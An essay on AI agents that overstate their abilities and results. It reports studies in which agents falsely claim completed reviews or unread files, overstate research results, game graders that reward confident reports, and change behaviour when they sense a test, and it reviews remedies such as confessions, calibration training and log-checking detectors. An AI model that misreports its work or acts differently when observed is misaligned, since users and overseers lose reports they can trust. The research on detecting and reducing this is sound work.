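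*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failures that users reported online, found that 10.3% of the reports involved an agent misstating what it had done, and 3.1% involved an agent misstating its tools or abilities, such as whether it could send an email. These are shares of reported failures, so they don't measure how often agents make false statements, and they leave out failures that users never noticed.

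Research agents overclaim too. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported, in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had failed to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, but their write-ups overstated the results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, agents completed all the engineering for two projects but misjudged what would make the work publishable. Misjudging the quality of one's own paper is more forgivable than claiming to have read an unopened file, because no one can check a paper's quality against a log.

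Developers' own tests are more encouraging. Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports a 4.6% rate of dishonest summaries of coding work, down from 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to Digital Applied (2026). The September card for the next version reports that false claims of completion fell further.

Yet Fable 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 39 of the 100 runs by Smyth and colleagues. The two results are compatible because one test covered code summaries and the other used long, deliberately demanding reviews. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) notes that the June card also documents failures from 886 internal sessions, in which the model skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. A single honesty rate is therefore a poor guide to a model's honesty on tasks unlike those tested.

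### Why training can reward overclaiming

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare language models to students who guess in exams. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know." A model that is 10% sure can expect 0.1 points from guessing and nothing from admitting doubt. Under this scoring, a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that admits uncertainty. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, including the coding benchmark SWE-bench, gave no credit for "I don't know."

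Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty for wrong answers. The test would state a confidence threshold t, and a wrong answer would cost t/(1−t) points, while a right answer would still earn one and "I don't know" would earn zero. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score from answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is above zero only when the model's confidence, p, is greater than the threshold, t. With a threshold of 75%, a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses three. If a model is 60% sure, its expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should decline to answer. If it is 80% sure, its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer.

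The same rule fits delegated tasks. In the earlier example, a success was worth $60 and a failure cost $200, or 3.33 times as much. That ratio is the penalty for a threshold of about 77%, which was also the success rate at which delegating broke even. Because the test specifies the threshold, a model could learn to adjust to it. A user might then tell an agent to order groceries when it is 60% sure and to buy flights only when it is 95% sure.

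This argument explains overconfident guesses better than false reports. A model asked for a stranger's birthday may have no way to find out, but an agent that claims to have read a file it never opened can check the record of its own actions. Smyth and colleagues suggest two explanations for such reports.

Models may misreport their abilities partly because training rewards the appearance of success. If the grader sees only the final report, an agent that admits it finished only half a review may score lower than one that falsely claims to have finished it. OpenAI attributed false claims by its earlier model o3 to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. AI graders may make this worse, since Advani found that they treat a confident closing message as evidence that the agent finished the job.

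The other explanation is that the training tasks were too easy. If a model always did the work it reported, training had no false claims of completion to penalise, and these appeared only when users set longer tasks. Coding agents may similarly learn to treat working code as a successful task. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* points out that software gives clear feedback when code fails to run, but none when the code runs and breaks a business policy.

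The explanations have different remedies. If graders are being fooled, they need to see the logs. If the tasks are too easy, developers need to train models on jobs the models cannot always finish. Smyth and colleagues did not test which explanation is right, and both could be.

### Remedies and their results

Changing the prompt is a simple way to reduce overconfidence. When Kaddour and colleagues told the copy of the model that reviewed fixes to look for bugs, it gave 45% of the failed fixes at least a 70% chance of success, down from 72% of them with the ordinary prompt. The bug-finding review cost 52 cents per task instead of 23.

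For GPT, the new prompt only lowered every estimate by a similar amount. Unlike the new prompt, adjusting the original estimates with a statistical formula almost eliminated the calibration error. Neither method improved GPT's discrimination, its ability to tell successes from failures. Claude's discrimination rose from 0.55 to 0.64, but this could also be due to chance.

Developers can also train a model to judge its own abilities. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained six small open models to choose between solving a problem and passing it to a stronger system. They had each model try every training problem five times to see which it could solve, then rewarded choices that matched the results.

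After this training, Qwen3-4B, one of these models, made the right choice on mathematics problems 87.8% of the time. That is a modest gain, because the model could solve roughly four in five of the problems, so always choosing to solve would have been right about as often. The gains on science questions were smaller. Models trained to copy the correct labels kept only about a third of their mathematical ability on average, while those trained with the reward method kept nearly all of it.

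Another approach is to train the model's stated confidence directly. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Mehul Damani and colleagues rewarded a model for correct answers and penalized it by the squared error of its stated confidence (the Brier score). This improved calibration without reducing accuracy, but the study covered question answering, not long tasks with tools.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to produce a "confession" after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. During training, a separate grader rewards the confession only for honesty, and nothing in it affects the reward for the main answer, so an agent that cut corners to get a higher reward for its answer is not penalized for admitting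 it.

In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. That is a share of all cases, including those in which the model did nothing wrong. If the model broke instructions in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess to 22% of its violations. OpenAI also trained the model against a grader that it could fool. The model's main answers got worse while appearing to improve, but its confessions became more accurate.

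A model can't confess to an error it has not detected, which limits how well confessions can reveal silent failures. Most of the violations that confessions missed occurred because the model was confused or did not recognise its mistake. OpenAI describes the work as a small-scale proof of concept.

It is hard to make honesty carry over to new tasks. After discovering o3's false claims, OpenAI trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. Smyth and colleagues tested three GPT-5.6 models released after that change. When these models left files unread, they still claimed a complete review 48% of the time. The share of misleading reviews rises to 94% if it includes those that did not mention the unread files.

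It may be easier to have another system check the report. Yang, He and colleagues built a detector from GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim in a report with the log. On 419 reports, it scored 93% on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising honest and false reports, about 13 points higher than the same model when simply asked to find false claims. A developer could run such a check before the user sees the report. It would catch "I checked the delivery charge" if the agent had not done so, but it would not detect a poor choice, such as an ugly chair.

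### What the developers' own standards ask for

OpenAI and Anthropic have both written down how they want their models to behave. Under the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, models should be forthright about their knowledge, confidence, capabilities and actions, especially where a reasonable user might be surprised. They also must not deliberately do weak work while implying that it is their best. OpenAI presents confessions as one way to ensure that its models follow such policies and report their actions truthfully.

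In its constitution, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks its Claude models to convey neither more nor less confidence than they have, and to be honest about what they did, what they did not do, and any mistakes they made. It also asks for "behaving consistently, whether or not you think you're being tested or observed," a passage quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026).

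These standards cover all three kinds of capability signal. But they describe the companies' aims, and neither document sets an error rate that a user could hold the company to.

Models vary in how well they meet the standards. *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports that Claude Mythos Preview scored 95.4% for honesty on a benchmark that pressures models to assert things they believe to be false. Anthropic says the later Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models because it more often follows system prompt instructions to make false claims that it judges fairly harmless. This matters when a business offers an agent to its customers, because the business writes the system prompt.

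### What an honest signal would require

A model's warning or assurance should at least vary with the task if it is to justify moving a loss. Developers can test this by asking the model to estimate its chance of success on a mix of easy and hard tasks, then measuring discrimination, which is how well the estimates separate its successes from its failures. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, the three models' estimates before starting work scored between 0.53 and 0.64, only a little better than guessing, though training can probably raise this.

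The test tasks also have to resemble the user's. An agent that accurately estimates its chance of solving coding problems might still misjudge its chance of getting a train refund. A developer could test the agent on new tasks and, with users' permission, a sample of real ones, then publish the results by type of errand and amount of money. Current evidence is limited because so much of it comes from programming.

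Models' ability to recognise tests is a further difficulty. Anthropic's analysis of its audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 indicated that in 43% of the transcripts, the model treated the situation as a test and this affected a substantive choice. cheema complains that the company hardly estimates how this changed the model's behaviour. Checking models' reports on real tasks against the task logs would avoid much of the problem.

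A good report would separate what the agent verified from what it assumed. If an agent reports, "I saw a total of $200 on the payment page, and I assumed that delivery was included," the user knows to check whether delivery was included. An evaluator could test for this by matching each check the agent claims to have made to an entry in the log, and by designing tasks that require known assumptions to see whether the agent reports them. Current agents fall well short, since 37% of real coding reports contain unsupported claims. But developers could probably meet this requirement before the others, because software can already do much of the matching.

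Users also need agents to admit failure without being asked, because a user who suspects nothing will not ask. Evaluators can test this by setting tasks that are impossible or too long and counting how often the agent discloses the problem in its ordinary report. In the file reviews, agents disclosed the problem in only 20% of incomplete runs, even though the prompt asked them to explain the scope of their work. Confessions also have to be requested, but a developer could have its software request one after every task and show the user the result.

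The agent should neither inflate its estimates to win business nor deflate them to avoid blame. For final reports, *MCAIR* (2026) defines the first error as claiming success that the log does not support, and the second as failing to claim success that the log does support.

The estimates an agent gives before a task need a different test. An evaluator could tell the agent in some runs that the user is choosing between rival products, and in others that its developer must pay for failures. An honest agent would give the same estimate in both cases.

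Models currently overestimate their chances of success more often than they underestimate them. Across the methods that Kaddour and colleagues tried, models predicted at least a 70% chance of success for 62% of the attempts that failed, but a chance below 30% for only 11% of those that succeeded. This imbalance reflects training in which developers lost little when their models overclaimed. If developers had to pay whenever an agent overstated its abilities, they would have a reason to train agents to understate them instead. The same tests would be needed to check whether they had done so.
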